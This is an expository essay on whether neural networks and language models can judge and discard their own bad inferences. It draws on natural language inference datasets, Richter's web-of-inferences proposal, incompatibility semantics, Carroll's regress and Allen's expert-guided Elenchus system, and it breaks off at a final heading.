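# Can a learning system judge its own inferences and discard the bad ones, and how could that be checked?

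## What does it mean for a system to judge its own inferences?

An inference is a step from one or more statements to another, as when someone learns that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet. People make inferences all day, mostly without noticing. Computer systems that learn from human writing learn to make them too, both good and bad. Usually someone else catches the bad ones, such as a teacher or a colleague who sees that the conclusion is false. Philosophers have long asked whether a learning system could catch its own bad inferences, and the question also has practical importance in machine learning.

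The basic unit is the *inferential link*, a learned relation between statements in which one supports, entails or excludes another. For example, "the dog is running" entails "an animal is moving" and excludes "the dog is asleep". A system has a link when it tends to respond to the first statement by moving to the second or rejecting it.

### Where a network's links come from

Computer scientists study these relations under the name natural language inference. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes a much-used collection of examples, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. It holds 570,152 pairs of English sentences, each with one of three labels. *Entailment* means that if the first sentence is true, the second is definitely true. *Contradiction* means that the second is then definitely false, and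 *neutral* means that it might be either. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". A sentence about a man inspecting a uniform contradicts "The man is sleeping". A sentence about two men smiling is neutral towards one about the men laughing at some cats.

About 2,500 online workers wrote the second sentences. Each worker saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and wrote one sentence for each label, using the caption and general knowledge of the world. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people then chose a label, and any label chosen by at least three of the five people, including the writer, became the official "gold" label. All five agreed on 58.3% of these pairs. The gold label differed from the writer's in 6.8%, and no label got three votes in 2%. In one pair, the caption describes a smiling woman in costume with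 an umbrella and the second sentence mentions "a happy woman in a fairy costume". The five people used all three labels for that pair.

Some of the answers depend on convention. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences report the same sinking, and is neutral towards it otherwise. Bowman and colleagues resolved this by treating both sentences as descriptions of a single scene.

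A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, it receives a pair and outputs a label. An algorithm then compares that label with the gold label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the network labels new pairs much as people would. Nobody writes rules such as "running excludes sitting" into it. A program can also do well at the task without grasping why a link holds. Bowman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on sentence length, word overlap, and the words and word pairs that occur, and it matched the gold label on 78.2% of the test pairs.

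The same point applies to large language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next word or word fragment in ordinary text. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) imagine a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given "sleep", it continues with "furiously". Further training on Wikipedia changes the continuation to "peacefully", because that is what mostly follows "sleep" in the new text. If "furiously" had usually followed "sleep" in Wikipedia, the model would have kept its original continuation.

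In *Logic, Language, and Calculus*, Richter (2020) objects that SNLI describes how people use language but doesn't assess whether the inferences are good. That is slightly too strong, since SNLI's workers had to judge what follows from what. But they made those judgments before training began, and the network receives only the results. Richter proposes that a model could assess each inference by its place in a wider web of inferences.

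### Good links and true statements

Some inferences are good because of their form alone. For example, if a card is green at the top, then it is red at the bottom; this card is green at the top, so it is red at the bottom. The inference remains valid when other statements consistently replace those about the card. Other inferences are good because of what their words mean, and philosophers call these *material inferences*. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the example of inferring "x is a mammal" from "x is a whale". Replacing "mammal" with "fish" makes the inference fail, even though its form is the same.

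The same conclusion can be reached by a formal or a material inference. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives the example of a man who wakes, recalls that it rained last night, combines this with his knowledge that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that they are wet. His inference is formal because the "if" statement is one of its premises. Someone who goes directly from rain to wet streets makes a material inference. Logicians have traditionally treated material inferences as formal ones with an unstated premise. Shea replies that a thinker may just have a habit of inferring that something is a mammal from the fact that it is a whale, without storing a general premise. This seems the more natural description of a network that has learned from examples.

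Material inferences are harder to grade because new information can defeat them, while a formally valid argument stays valid whatever premises are added. For example, "It is raining, so the streets are wet" fails for a street with a roof over it. A single failure therefore does not prove that a material inference is bad.

A bad link is also different from a false statement. Suppose a woman hears water on the window, believes that it is raining and concludes that the streets are wet, but the noise came from a neighbour's sprinkler. Her belief about the rain is false, and perhaps her conclusion is too, but the link between them is fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* likewise notes that a valid formal argument may have a false conclusion if its premises are false. Shea takes an example of the reverse case from Boghossian, in which a highly strung man finds himself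 concluding "there's so much suffering in the world" whenever he thinks "I'm having so much fun". Both statements may well be true, but the first gives no support to the second, and checking his beliefs one at a time would not reveal the bad link.

### External oracles

An *external oracle* is a source outside the system that settles whether an inference is good, such as an answer key, a proof checker, an experiment or a person. Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", has an excellent one. Statement A entails statement B if no assignment of true and false to the basic statements makes "A and not B" true. For example, "it is raining and cold" entails "it is raining", because nothing could make the first true and the second false. Checking all 2ⁿ assignments for *n* basic statements may take a long time, but it requires no judgement. Richter reports that Evans and colleagues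 used this test in 2018 to study whether neural networks can recognise entailment between formulas.

Chess has an oracle for whether a move is legal, and a weather forecaster can check a forecast against the next day's weather. Ethics has no oracle that all parties accept, and neither do questions about what would have happened if a war had gone the other way. Everyday material inference falls between these cases. SNLI uses the majority judgment of five people in place of an oracle, which works well for simple scenes, such as dogs in fields, but less well where people disagree or share a mistake.

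Even a perfect answer key may fail to expose a bad inference. A schoolchild who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. Checking the first answer against the key wouldn't reveal the faulty step, so the error would go unnoticed until the method produced a wrong answer.

### Following a rule, assessing it and dropping it

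Following a rule and assessing it are separate abilities. The logician Arthur Prior made up a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from any statement *p* one may infer "*p* tonk *q*", and from "*p* tonk *q*" one may infer *q*. A program could start with "it is raining", infer "it is raining tonk the moon is made of cheese", and then infer that the moon is made of cheese. It would have followed both rules correctly, but the rules are bad. Gottlieb and colleagues make a similar observation about affirming the consequent, the step from "if F then G" and "G" to "F". This is a definite rule that a mind could have built in, but it is a bad one. A system can also follow a good rule without being able to assess it. Shea takes from the philosopher Michael Dummett the case of a student whom an "International Academy of Logic" has drilled to make a valid step in a proof. The student makes it every time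 but cannot see why the next line follows.

People often confuse three tasks when they talk about a system "correcting its own reasoning". Suppose a system infers from "this person is a surgeon" that "this person is a man". *Assessing* the inference means judging it, in this case as bad. *Discarding* it means changing the system so that it stops making the inference. *Checking the assessment* means finding out whether the judgment was right.

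Any of these can happen without the others. Shea doubts that recognising a faulty habit is enough to remove it, since the habit may return when there is no time to reflect. His example is the natural assumption that for any property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. Philosophy students learn that this leads to contradiction (consider the set of all sets that are not members of themselves), yet on Shea's account they remain inclined to make the inference, only more hesitantly. Conversely, the toy model that stopped continuing "sleep" with "furiously" dropped a link that nobody had assessed. A system might also assess and discard links very efficiently but throw out good ones, so its verdicts need checking. Checking is routine when an oracle exists, but otherwise it is the hardest of the three.

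### Does inferring already involve judging?

Boghossian proposes that to infer is to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition. The man with the morbid turn of mind does not seem to *infer* that there is suffering in the world. The thought just arrives, and on Boghossian's view he has no sense that one thought supports the other. If Boghossian is right, anything that infers already judges its own steps, at least in a minimal way.

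It is hard to say what this "taking" consists in. Suppose it is a further belief that these premises support this conclusion. That belief looks like another premise, so the thinker now has to take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, which requires another belief, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895. According to Shea, Boghossian answers that the belief is tacit, meaning that it stays in the background and the thinker can produce it when challenged. Shea finds this unsatisfying because a background belief does not explain why a step feels right as one makes it, and because small children and animals may reason without any concept of one thing following from another.

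Others reject the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian about what it demands and concludes that it should be abandoned. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, accepts that it is coherent but argues that it cannot account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, keep a weaker version, on which a rule that is built into the mind's architecture and guides its transitions is enough for implicit taking.

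In Shea's account, a feeling takes the role that a belief has in Boghossian's. People have feelings of confidence about many of their mental processes. For example, people who judge which way most dots in a moving cloud are going can also report how sure they are, and these reports are a broadly reliable guide to whether they were right. Shea suggests that inferential steps come with a similar "feeling of reliability", and that a weak feeling makes the thinker pause. Most people find the green card inference above smoother than this one, though both are valid: if the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom; it is not yellow at the bottom; so it is not blue at the top. Shea thinks experience adjusts the feeling, which weakens when a pattern of inference has led to contradictions or failed expectations, or when other people balk at its conclusions.

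This is a hypothesis with little direct evidence. The experiments on reasoning that Shea cites mostly measured confidence in the conclusion, whereas he needs a feeling that attaches to the step. Still, the hypothesis shows how a system could assess its links without any theory of what makes a link good. It also stops the regress, since the feeling has to be reliable but doesn't need a second feeling to support it. The thinker typically cannot tell whether the feeling is reliable. Finding out requires comparing it with the actual success of the inferences. Shea guesses, from research on other such feelings, that it tracks success "not very well, but well enough to be useful".

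Siegel argues in *Inference without Reckoning* that inference does not require any self-awareness. In one example, you are waiting in line at the post office when it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expression and the way she handles the packages, but you could not say so if asked. Siegel counts this as inference because how justified your conclusion is depends on how good those cues are as evidence of kindness.

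A defender of the taking condition might say that you at least believe that *something* about the clerk shows kindness. Siegel answers that you drew your conclusion from the particular cues, not from this vague belief. The defender could instead propose a specific belief about those cues that you cannot bring to mind, but it is hard to see what that adds to the fact that you responded to them. Siegel also rejects the claim that without such a belief the mind is merely pushed from one state to the next. An inference is a response to information, whereas someone who changes the subject from salt to pepper is responding only to the concept of salt, whatever was being said about it. On her view, appreciating the evidence consists in responding to it properly.

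Part of this dispute is over the word "inference". Boghossian considers only reasoning that is conscious and voluntary, if often quick, and could reply that the judgment about the clerk is not inference in his sense. The disagreement still matters for machines, though a system's judgments of its own steps need checking on either view. If Siegel is right, a system may infer competently without judging its steps, so self-assessment has to be added. If Boghossian is right, a system that infers always judges its steps, but it may judge them wrongly, since one can take a bad reason for a good one.

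### Language models

Whether language models infer at all is disputed. Stoljar and Zhang argued in 2024 that they do not even think, because a thinker must be rational, meaning that most of its inferences are correct, and language models are not rational. Gottlieb and colleagues reject this argument. A system that reasons badly is still reasoning, just as a pupil whose inference is marked incorrect has still made an inference.

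Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that language models, if they think at all, probably only associate. They base this on what can change a transition from one mental state to another. Someone who got sick after eating lutefisk will still feel ill at the smell of it, even after learning that poison, not the fish itself, caused the sickness. Giving someone reasons does not remove an association, but two other methods do: *extinction*, which is repeated exposure to one thing without the other, and *counterconditioning*, which attaches a new reward or penalty. They think further training on text resembles extinction, and training on human ratings resembles counterconditioning. Adjusting the setting that controls how random the output is does not act on any particular transition. A user can also give the model a reason in conversation and watch it change its answer. They deny that this counts,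 because conversation leaves the weights unchanged, and a model's beliefs, if it has any, are presumably in its weights. The model therefore cannot have come to believe the reason.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that only a standing belief can serve as a reason. Siegel allows inferences from suppositions that a thinker merely accepts for the moment, and a statement in a conversation might be such a supposition. Shea's whale example suggests another test. Adding "not" to "x is a whale" should stop the step to "x is a mammal". A bare association between the two concepts would be unaffected, so a model that passes is responding to more than the pair of concepts.

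Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, distinguishes inference, which he regards as something a thinker does, from argument. Whether an argument's premises support its conclusion does not depend on who or what produced the argument. In practice, the model's frozen weights matter more. A model's output may correctly describe one of its habitual steps as bad, but the weights that produced the step will be the same when the conversation ends.

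## How could a web of premises and consequences expose a bad inference?

A system with no answer key can still compare an inference with the other inferences it makes. Richter bases his proposal on this comparison, because he holds that a statement has meaning only through its possible premises and consequences, so nobody can judge an inference in isolation. For example, someone who has learned only that being a bird excludes being an animal has no reason to doubt it until they also learn that sparrows are birds and that sparrows are animals.

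### Why Richter wants to combine two networks

Networks trained on everyday language learn which inferences people make. Richter objects that calling an inference correct involves more than this. He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Geach: "If the policeman's statement is true, the motorist touched 60 mph." A person who accepts this, and also accepts that the policeman's statement is true, is committed to the claim about the speed and makes a mistake if she then denies it. A record of which sentences tend to occur together does not contain such commitments.

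Networks trained on logical formulas do have a standard of correctness, because propositional logic has an entailment test that settles every case. But the test ignores what words mean, so it cannot settle whether turtles are animals. Richter suggests joining a network trained on formulas to one trained on real words. The links between words would then belong to a larger space of logical relations, and the model could draw further inferences from them. He expects this would let the model "self-assess the goodness of inferences" and discard the bad ones.

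Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014) describe the word network, which picks one of seven relations between two given words, in *Learning Distributed Word Representations for Natural Logic Reasoning*. MacCartney and Manning (2009) had defined these relations in *An extended model of natural logic* by comparing the sets of things the words apply to. The relations include entailment ("turtle" and "reptile"), equivalence ("couch" and "sofa"), exclusion where a thing may be neither ("turtle" and "warthog"), and exclusion where it must be one or the other ("able" and "unable").

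Bowman and colleagues invented 80 words, each naming a random set drawn from the same seven objects, and trained neural networks on half of the 6,400 true statements about pairs of these words. The better of two network designs correctly labelled 98.1% of the remaining statements that followed logically from the training half, and 87.7% of those that the training half did not settle. A user could not tell from the labels which answers followed from the training statements and which were good guesses.

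Another experiment used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. The network learned to tell whether one noun was more general than another, more specific, or directly under the same heading. It was 99.95% accurate on held-out pairs, compared with 37% for always giving the most common answer. All of the nouns named organisms, so the network never learned that "turtle" excludes "chair". Richter quotes that example, which is an illustration from the paper's introduction.

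The formula network comes from *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, in which Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018) trained several network designs on 100,000 pairs of formulas. A conventional solver labelled each pair by running the entailment test. Each formula appeared in one pair where the entailment holds and one where it fails, to keep the networks from relying on superficial cues. For example, "*p*" entails "*p* or *q*", and "not *p* and not *q*" entails "not *q*", but swapping the conclusions makes both entailments fail.

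PossibleWorldNet, the paper's best design, imitates the definition of entailment. To judge whether formula A entails formula B, it evaluates both in up to 256 imagined situations, each represented by random numbers, and scores how well each situation fits the pattern "if A holds, B holds". It then multiplies the scores, so a single clear counterexample pulls the result towards zero. On formulas similar in size to the training ones, its accuracy was 98.6% according to the paper's results table, but 99.3% according to the text. Accuracy fell to 73.4% on much larger formulas, with 18 variables on average, where guessing would score 50% and the best of the other designs scored 59.3%.

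Richter does not explain how to join the two networks. Perhaps the word network would supply links such as "turtle entails animal", and the formula network would work out what follows from them. Evans and colleagues speculate that their design could handle entailment between ordinary sentences. *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics* is also a partial precedent. In it, Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014) trained one type of network on the seven relations and, in a separate experiment, on propositional formulas. The network got over 99% of short, unfamiliar formulas right. However, an outside procedure computed all the labels, and the network did not assess any of them.

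Using a neural network for the logical half also introduces the risk of errors. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that neural networks, unlike classical solvers, do not guarantee correct outputs even after a lot of training. Evans and colleagues' network learned from a solver's verdicts, so it imperfectly copies a solver that was already available. It would be useful only for statements that nobody has translated into formulas.

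### Turtles, chairs and birds

A web that exposes bad links requires only a list of which statements are incompatible and a rule for deriving entailments from that list, so the idea doesn't depend on either network. Richter takes the notion of incompatibility from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who bases a theory of meaning on it. The rule is that *p* entails *q* when everything incompatible with *q* is also incompatible with *p*. "This is a turtle" is more specific than "this is an animal", so it should rule out everything the broader claim rules out, and more.

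*Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics* (Fermüller and Hafner, 2022) gives the full rule, which covers sets of statements. Pairs are enough for Richter's animals, but three statements can be incompatible even though any two of them are compatible, as with "Anna is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carl" and "Carl is taller than Anna".

Suppose a system has learned some exclusions among five statements about one object: that it is an animal, a turtle, a bird, a chair or a piece of furniture. The middle column below shows what the three animal statements exclude. Exclusion works in both directions, so if "turtle" excludes "bird", "bird" also excludes "turtle".

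| Statement | Excludes at first | Excludes after the bad link |
|---|---|---|
| animal | chair, furniture | chair, furniture, bird |
| turtle | chair, furniture, bird | chair, furniture, bird |
| bird | chair, furniture, turtle | chair, furniture, turtle, animal |

At first, "animal" excludes "chair" and "furniture". "Turtle" and "bird" also exclude both, so each entails "animal". The reverse entailments fail, as they should. For example, "animal" does not entail "turtle", because "turtle" excludes "bird" and "animal" does not. The system has therefore derived from exclusions alone that turtles and birds are animals.

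Suppose the system learns the bad link "bird excludes animal", perhaps from texts that mention "animals and birds" as if these were separate groups. As the right-hand column shows, "animal" now excludes "chair", "furniture" and "bird". "Turtle" still excludes all three, so it still entails "animal". But "bird" does not exclude itself, so it no longer excludes everything that "animal" excludes, and therefore no longer entails "animal".

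The bad link also makes "animal" and "turtle" exclude exactly the same things, so by the rule every animal is a turtle. Adding "dog" to the web would remove this error, because "turtle" excludes "dog" and "animal" does not, but it would not restore the entailment from "bird" to "animal".

Nothing in the right-hand column is contradictory. Birds have become a third kind of thing, alongside animals and furniture, and a system with only these links has no basis for rejecting any of them. The fault shows only if the system has separately learned that birds are animals. By the rule, "bird" must then exclude everything that "animal" excludes. Since "animal" now excludes "bird", "bird" must exclude itself, so nothing could be a bird.

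Even this is a fault only if there are birds, because a phrase that applies to nothing, such as "round square cupola", does exclude itself. MacCartney and Manning set such phrases aside by assuming that every expression applies to something. A self-assessing system would need to make the same assumption or to have observed some birds.

### Which link should go?

The clash shows that "bird excludes animal" and "birds are animals" cannot both stay, but not which one to drop. Dropping the exclusion restores the original web. Dropping the entailment also leaves a consistent web, in which birds are neither animals nor furniture.

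More links can break the tie. Suppose the system has also learned that sparrows are birds and that sparrows are animals. If "bird" excludes "animal", then "sparrow" must exclude itself, even if the system drops "birds are animals". The system would also have to drop one of the sparrow links, and do the same for owls and penguins. Dropping the exclusion instead would resolve all these contradictions. That makes it the sensible choice if most of the neighbouring links are right. But if the system's sources repeat a mistake often enough, counting links this way will favour the mistake.

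The web may also lack the statement that would produce a clash. In their WordNet data, Bowman and colleagues treat nouns directly under the same heading as mutually exclusive, which they acknowledge is a loose approximation. Their example is "dalmatian", "pug" and "puppy" under "dog". But a pug can be a puppy, so a network that reproduces these labels perfectly has wrongly learned that no pug is a puppy, and is scored as correct. The term "pug puppy" would expose the error, since it entails both words and would therefore have to exclude itself. The data don't include that term because they contain only single-word nouns.

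### Blaming the wrong link

Richter uses the example mainly to explain why "chair" is a better contradiction of "turtle" than "bird" is. If something is a turtle, it is not a chair, and turtles are animals. One could then "infer" (his quotation marks) that a chair is not an animal, which is true. With "bird" in place of "chair", the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that a bird is not an animal. He takes this as a sign that "chair" supports more good inferences.

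But "turtle excludes bird" is true. The mistake is the step from "not a turtle" to "not an animal". The valid step is the reverse, from "not an animal" to "not a turtle", as Richter says elsewhere in the paper.

MacCartney and Manning took each pair of their seven relations, one between *x* and *y* and the other between *y* and *z*, and worked out what follows about *x* and *z*. Of the 49 combinations, 32 allow only one relation between *x* and *z*, and 17 allow several. Richter's step is one of the 17. If *x* excludes *y* and *y* entails *z*, five of the seven relations between *x* and *z* are still possible, including exclusion, as with chairs and animals, and entailment, as with birds and animals. The conclusion about chairs is therefore true by luck, like the schoolchild's 1/4. A sound argument for it is that chairs are furniture and furniture excludes animals.

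If a system judged its own links by their consequences, and used Richter's step to find those consequences, it would trace the false conclusion about birds back to "turtle excludes bird". It would then discard that good link and keep the faulty way of reasoning. A web can expose bad links only if the system draws consequences from it by valid steps, so the system needs some sound logic before it begins.

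Longer chains of inference can also stop being informative. In MacCartney and Manning's computer experiments with randomly chosen relations, it took only five joins on average before nothing followed about how the first and last terms were related. Chains of pure entailment, such as turtle to reptile to animal, don't have this problem. But widening the web, as Richter proposes, adds many paths that yield no conclusion.

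Richter's preference for "chair" does have some basis. "Turtle excludes chair" follows from the broader link "animal excludes furniture", which also separates every other kind of animal from every other kind of furniture. "Turtle excludes bird" has a narrower reach. The chair link is therefore a sign of a more useful generalisation, but both links are equally correct.

### Missing links and exceptions

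The rule treats statements as compatible when the web records no exclusion between them, which causes trouble when the system hasn't learned the exclusion yet. Fermüller and Hafner show this with two statements, "It is raining in Vienna" and "It is raining in New York". If the web contains only these statements, neither excludes anything, so everything incompatible with one is trivially incompatible with the other, and each entails the other. If the system adds "It is not raining in Vienna" and treats it as compatible with rain in New York, then rain in New York no longer entails rain in Vienna. The opposite entailment remains until the web also contains something that excludes rain in New York.

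A web of premises and consequences must be able to lose entailments as it grows. Brandom's construction does not allow this, because it requires old entailments to stay when the language expands. Fermüller and Hafner point out that, as a result, "It is not raining in Vienna" would have to exclude "It is raining in New York".

A good entailment can also disappear because a link is missing. Suppose the system adds "table" to the original animal web and learns that "animal" excludes it, but has not yet learned that "bird" does too. "Bird" then stops entailing "animal", just as it did after the bad link. The system can tell the two cases apart if it has separately learned that birds are animals. In this case the rule only makes "bird" exclude "table", which is harmless, whereas with the bad link it made "bird" exclude itself. Without that separate knowledge, the two cases look much the same.

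Such gaps would be common in practice. Bowman and colleagues' WordNet data contain 36,772 relations among 3,217 nouns. Those nouns form over five million pairs, so the data include labels for fewer than one pair in a hundred.

Another difficulty is that the rule, which works well for turtles and animals, would mark many sensible inferences as bad because they have exceptions. One example is the inference from rain to wet streets. By the rule, rain entails wet streets only if everything that excludes wet streets also excludes rain. "The streets are dry" excludes wet streets but is compatible with rain, since a street may have a roof, so the rule rejects the inference. The system also can't accept the inference and make an exception later. Fermüller and Hafner note that in Brandom's system, statements that clash still clash whatever one adds to them, so extra premises never cancel an entailment.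 Richter, by contrast, wants incompatibility to capture inferences that new information can defeat.

### What the proposal leaves out

Richter's paper gives no measure of how good an inference is and no algorithm for finding or discarding bad ones. It also reports no experiments and does not test the model's evaluations of itself. Richter calls joining the two networks an interesting task but does not attempt it.

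It is not obvious how to compute the score. Richter's comparison of "chair" and "bird" suggests counting the good inferences that a link supports, but the system would first have to know which inferences are good. Counting clashes avoids this circularity, though it scores "bird excludes animal" and "birds are animals" equally until other links are added. Rewarding links with a wide reach would favour sweeping falsehoods such as "nothing that flies is an animal", which would separate many things from one another.

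An algorithm would also have to deal with the way networks store what they learn. In the table above, discarding a link means deleting an entry. Bowman and colleagues' network instead stores a list of numbers for each word, and the same numbers for "bird" determine its relation to every other word. Changing them to remove the bad link "bird excludes animal" could disturb many good ones.

To test this, someone would need a collection of links whose quality is known independently, and would count how many bad links and how many good links the model discards. Counting the good ones is essential because a model could remove every clash in its web by discarding a good link such as "birds are animals".

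## What makes an inference good when there is no outside judge?

When a system discards "bird excludes animal" because keeping it would create more clashes than dropping it, it applies a standard, and that standard may be wrong. The system could test it against another standard, but that one may be wrong too. Without an outside judge, it is unclear where the testing should stop.

### The Tortoise's notebook

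Lewis Carroll's comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (*Mind*, 1895) shows how a demand for support can go on forever. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple argument from geometry. Its premises are (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Its conclusion is (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other.

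The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, so Achilles asks him to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write C in his notebook, but still does not accept Z. Someone might accept A, B and C without accepting that Z follows from them. Achilles then adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then E, which includes D among the conditions. *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* ends months later, when the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects "several millions more".

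Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction to Carroll's dialogue, that nobody replied to it in his lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a puzzle he published the year before. Philosophers now regard the dialogue as a classic. Its usual moral, as Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* explains, is that a logical system needs rules of inference as well as axioms. For example, a computer program may store "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet", but it draws no conclusion until an instruction combines them, and storing another "if" statement does not change the instructions.

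The philosopher Peter Winch described inference as a skill. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes him as writing that learning to infer "is learning to do something". On this view, Carroll's regress ends when the thinker simply makes the step. But a program that follows the rules for "tonk" also makes the step, and its rules are bad. Avoiding the regress therefore doesn't establish whether a system's way of inferring is any good.

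### Formal validity

One place to stop is formal logic. Any two machines that correctly run the entailment test for propositional logic will agree, whatever anyone's opinion.

Most of what a system learns from ordinary text is material inference, which depends on content rather than logical form. *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) compares inferring "the streets are wet" from "it is raining" with inferring "the streets are dry" from the same statement. People accept the first inference and reject the second, although neither is formally valid. Adding the premise "if it is raining, the streets are wet" makes the first valid, but adding "if it is raining, the streets are dry" does the same for the second. The system then has to choose between the two premises, and validity does not help it do that.

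A defender of logic could say that we choose premises by observation, and that logic was never meant to choose them. This works well for "all whales are mammals", but less well for "if it rains, the streets get wet", which is false as stated because some streets have roofs. A true version would have to list every exception, which nobody could do.

The rules of logic also need some support. Being formal is not enough, because the rules for the invented connective "tonk" are as formal as any others, yet they allow any statement to be derived from any other. An argument that *modus ponens* (the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q") never leads from truth to falsehood will almost certainly use modus ponens. Perhaps the best reply is that every assessment has to use some rules, and these have survived more scrutiny than their rivals. That is a sensible reason to trust them, but it depends on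 a history of people checking one another's reasoning.

### Holding people to what they say

The philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom make this kind of checking the basis of good inference. According to Allen, Sellars revived the medieval distinction between formal and material consequence in 1953, and Brandom developed it in 1994. Both treat material inference as basic. The meaning of "rain" partly consists in its support for "wet", and someone who saw no connection between them would not fully understand "rain".

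Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. A woman who asserts that it is raining takes on a commitment, and others can hold her to its consequences. If she then walks outside in her socks and complains that the pavement is wet, they can point out that she should have expected it. They can also ask what entitles her to say that it is raining. Everyone keeps track of what the others are committed to and entitled to, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*. Roughly, an inference is good if people who accept its premises are properly held to its conclusion.

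This account suggests an answer to the Tortoise. On Brandom's view, words like "if" let people state inferences they already make and enforce. "If it is raining, the streets are wet" states one such inference, which was good before anyone put it into words. Achilles's mistake was to think that the written "if" was what obliged the Tortoise to accept Z. The Tortoise committed himself to Z when he granted A and B, and other speakers could have told him so.

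Hlobil and Brandom (2025) formalized the idea as a *material base*. In Allen's description, the base contains a stock of simple sentences and a record of which combinations of assertions and denials are incoherent. If Γ and Δ are sets of sentences, "Γ |~ Δ" means that asserting everything in Γ while denying everything in Δ is incoherent. For example, rain implies wet streets because it is incoherent to assert "it is raining" while denying "the streets are wet". For exclusions, Δ is empty, since asserting both "this is a turtle" and "this is a chair" is incoherent without denying anything.

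The base has to meet only one condition, called *Containment*: asserting and denying the same sentence is always incoherent. Two familiar features of logic are optional:

- Adding premises can defeat an inference. Someone who asserts "it is raining" and "this street has a roof" can coherently deny that the street is wet. Brandom's earlier incompatibility rule did not allow this.
- Good steps need not form a good chain. From "Pip is a penguin" one may infer "Pip is a bird", and from "Pip is a bird" one may infer "Pip can fly". It does not follow that one may infer "Pip can fly" from "Pip is a penguin".

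Hlobil and Brandom also show how to add "and", "or", "not" and "if" to any such base. The enlarged system includes every inference that is valid in classical logic but adds no new ones between the simple sentences. One can therefore state in it that penguins are birds and that birds fly without having to conclude that penguins fly.

A material base records which inferences are good. It doesn't determine them, so someone has to fill it in.

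### A language model that asks and an expert who answers

Allen built a dialogue system called Elenchus to do this. A human expert states a position on a topic by asserting some statements and denying others. A language model then proposes *tensions*, which are claims that some of these assertions and denials conflict. The expert can accept a tension and resolve it by withdrawing or rewording a statement, or contest it by replying that there is no conflict. The program adds only accepted tensions to the material base.

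Suppose an expert asserts "every surgeon has a medical degree" and "Maria is a surgeon", but denies "Maria has a medical degree". The model should point out the conflict. If the expert then drops the denial, the program records that the two assertions imply the third statement. If the model instead objects that "Maria" is a woman's name, the expert can contest the objection, and the program does not record the bad inference.

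The language model is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which follows a 786-line set of instructions. It stores every statement and tension as a separate entry on GitHub, a website for managing software projects. Anyone who doubts a link in the finished base can look up the exchange that produced it.

Allen tested the system on PROV-O, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard vocabulary for recording where data came from. The test covered one section of the specification, about 350 words long, which defines entities (such as a file), activities (such as editing the file) and agents (such as the person who edits it). The expert had co-edited the PROV specifications. The model extracted ten initial commitments from the text and raised seven challenges about points that the text left open. One was whether an entity can change, given that the text defines it as having fixed aspects.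 The expert replied that what counts as the same entity depends on the context.

The session ended with 19 commitments, no denials, no open tensions and nine accepted implications. Allen compared the seven challenges with a 2015 history of the standard. Moreau and colleagues had reconstructed its design from 8,820 emails, 666 logged issues and 152 teleconferences. Six of the challenges matched design problems in that history, which is a good result for one conversation about a page of text and suggests that the model's challenges were sensible.

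Allen then used an automated reasoner to check the structure of the base, and argues that its features match the designers' decisions. For example, the expert accepted that the definition of "entity" implies the claim about context, and that the claim about context implies that PROV's extended vocabulary adds expressive power. But the definition does not imply the claim about the vocabulary. Allen connects this gap to the designers' wish to keep a small core separate from the extensions.

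This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the base does not distinguish an inference that the expert would reject from one that never came up. A system would need that distinction to discard bad links. By Allen's definition, the base contains only the nine implications that the expert accepted and the trivial ones that Containment requires, so any other implication between simple sentences fails automatically. In the reasoner's output, for instance, adding a premise about the extended vocabulary defeats the step from the definition of "entity" to the claim about context. But the expert never said that it did, and the implication with the extra premise is missing because nobody asked about it. The same applies to 34 pairs of statements from different parts of the discussion that Allen reports as independent.

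The expert also discarded little during the session, withdrawing one commitment, about whether a single PROV relation was enough to identify an entity across contexts, after remembering that another document covered the matter. Most of the other answers added detail. Allen describes the case as an illustration that the method can work from start to finish, and acknowledges that it did not test whether the model could reveal a conflict the expert had never noticed. Only one expert took part, so it is unknown whether another would have produced a similar base.

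If the model in Elenchus proposes a conflict that does not exist, the expert contests it and loses a little time. But if the model misses a real conflict, nobody may ever notice. Allen regards missed conflicts as the more serious problem, because the model's blind spots could leave systematic gaps in the base.

In Elenchus, the expert has the final say throughout, and so serves as an external oracle. The inferences being examined are also the expert's, not the model's. Elenchus shows how a language model could help assess inferences, but the model's judgements count only when the expert agrees with them.

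### Can a whole community be wrong?

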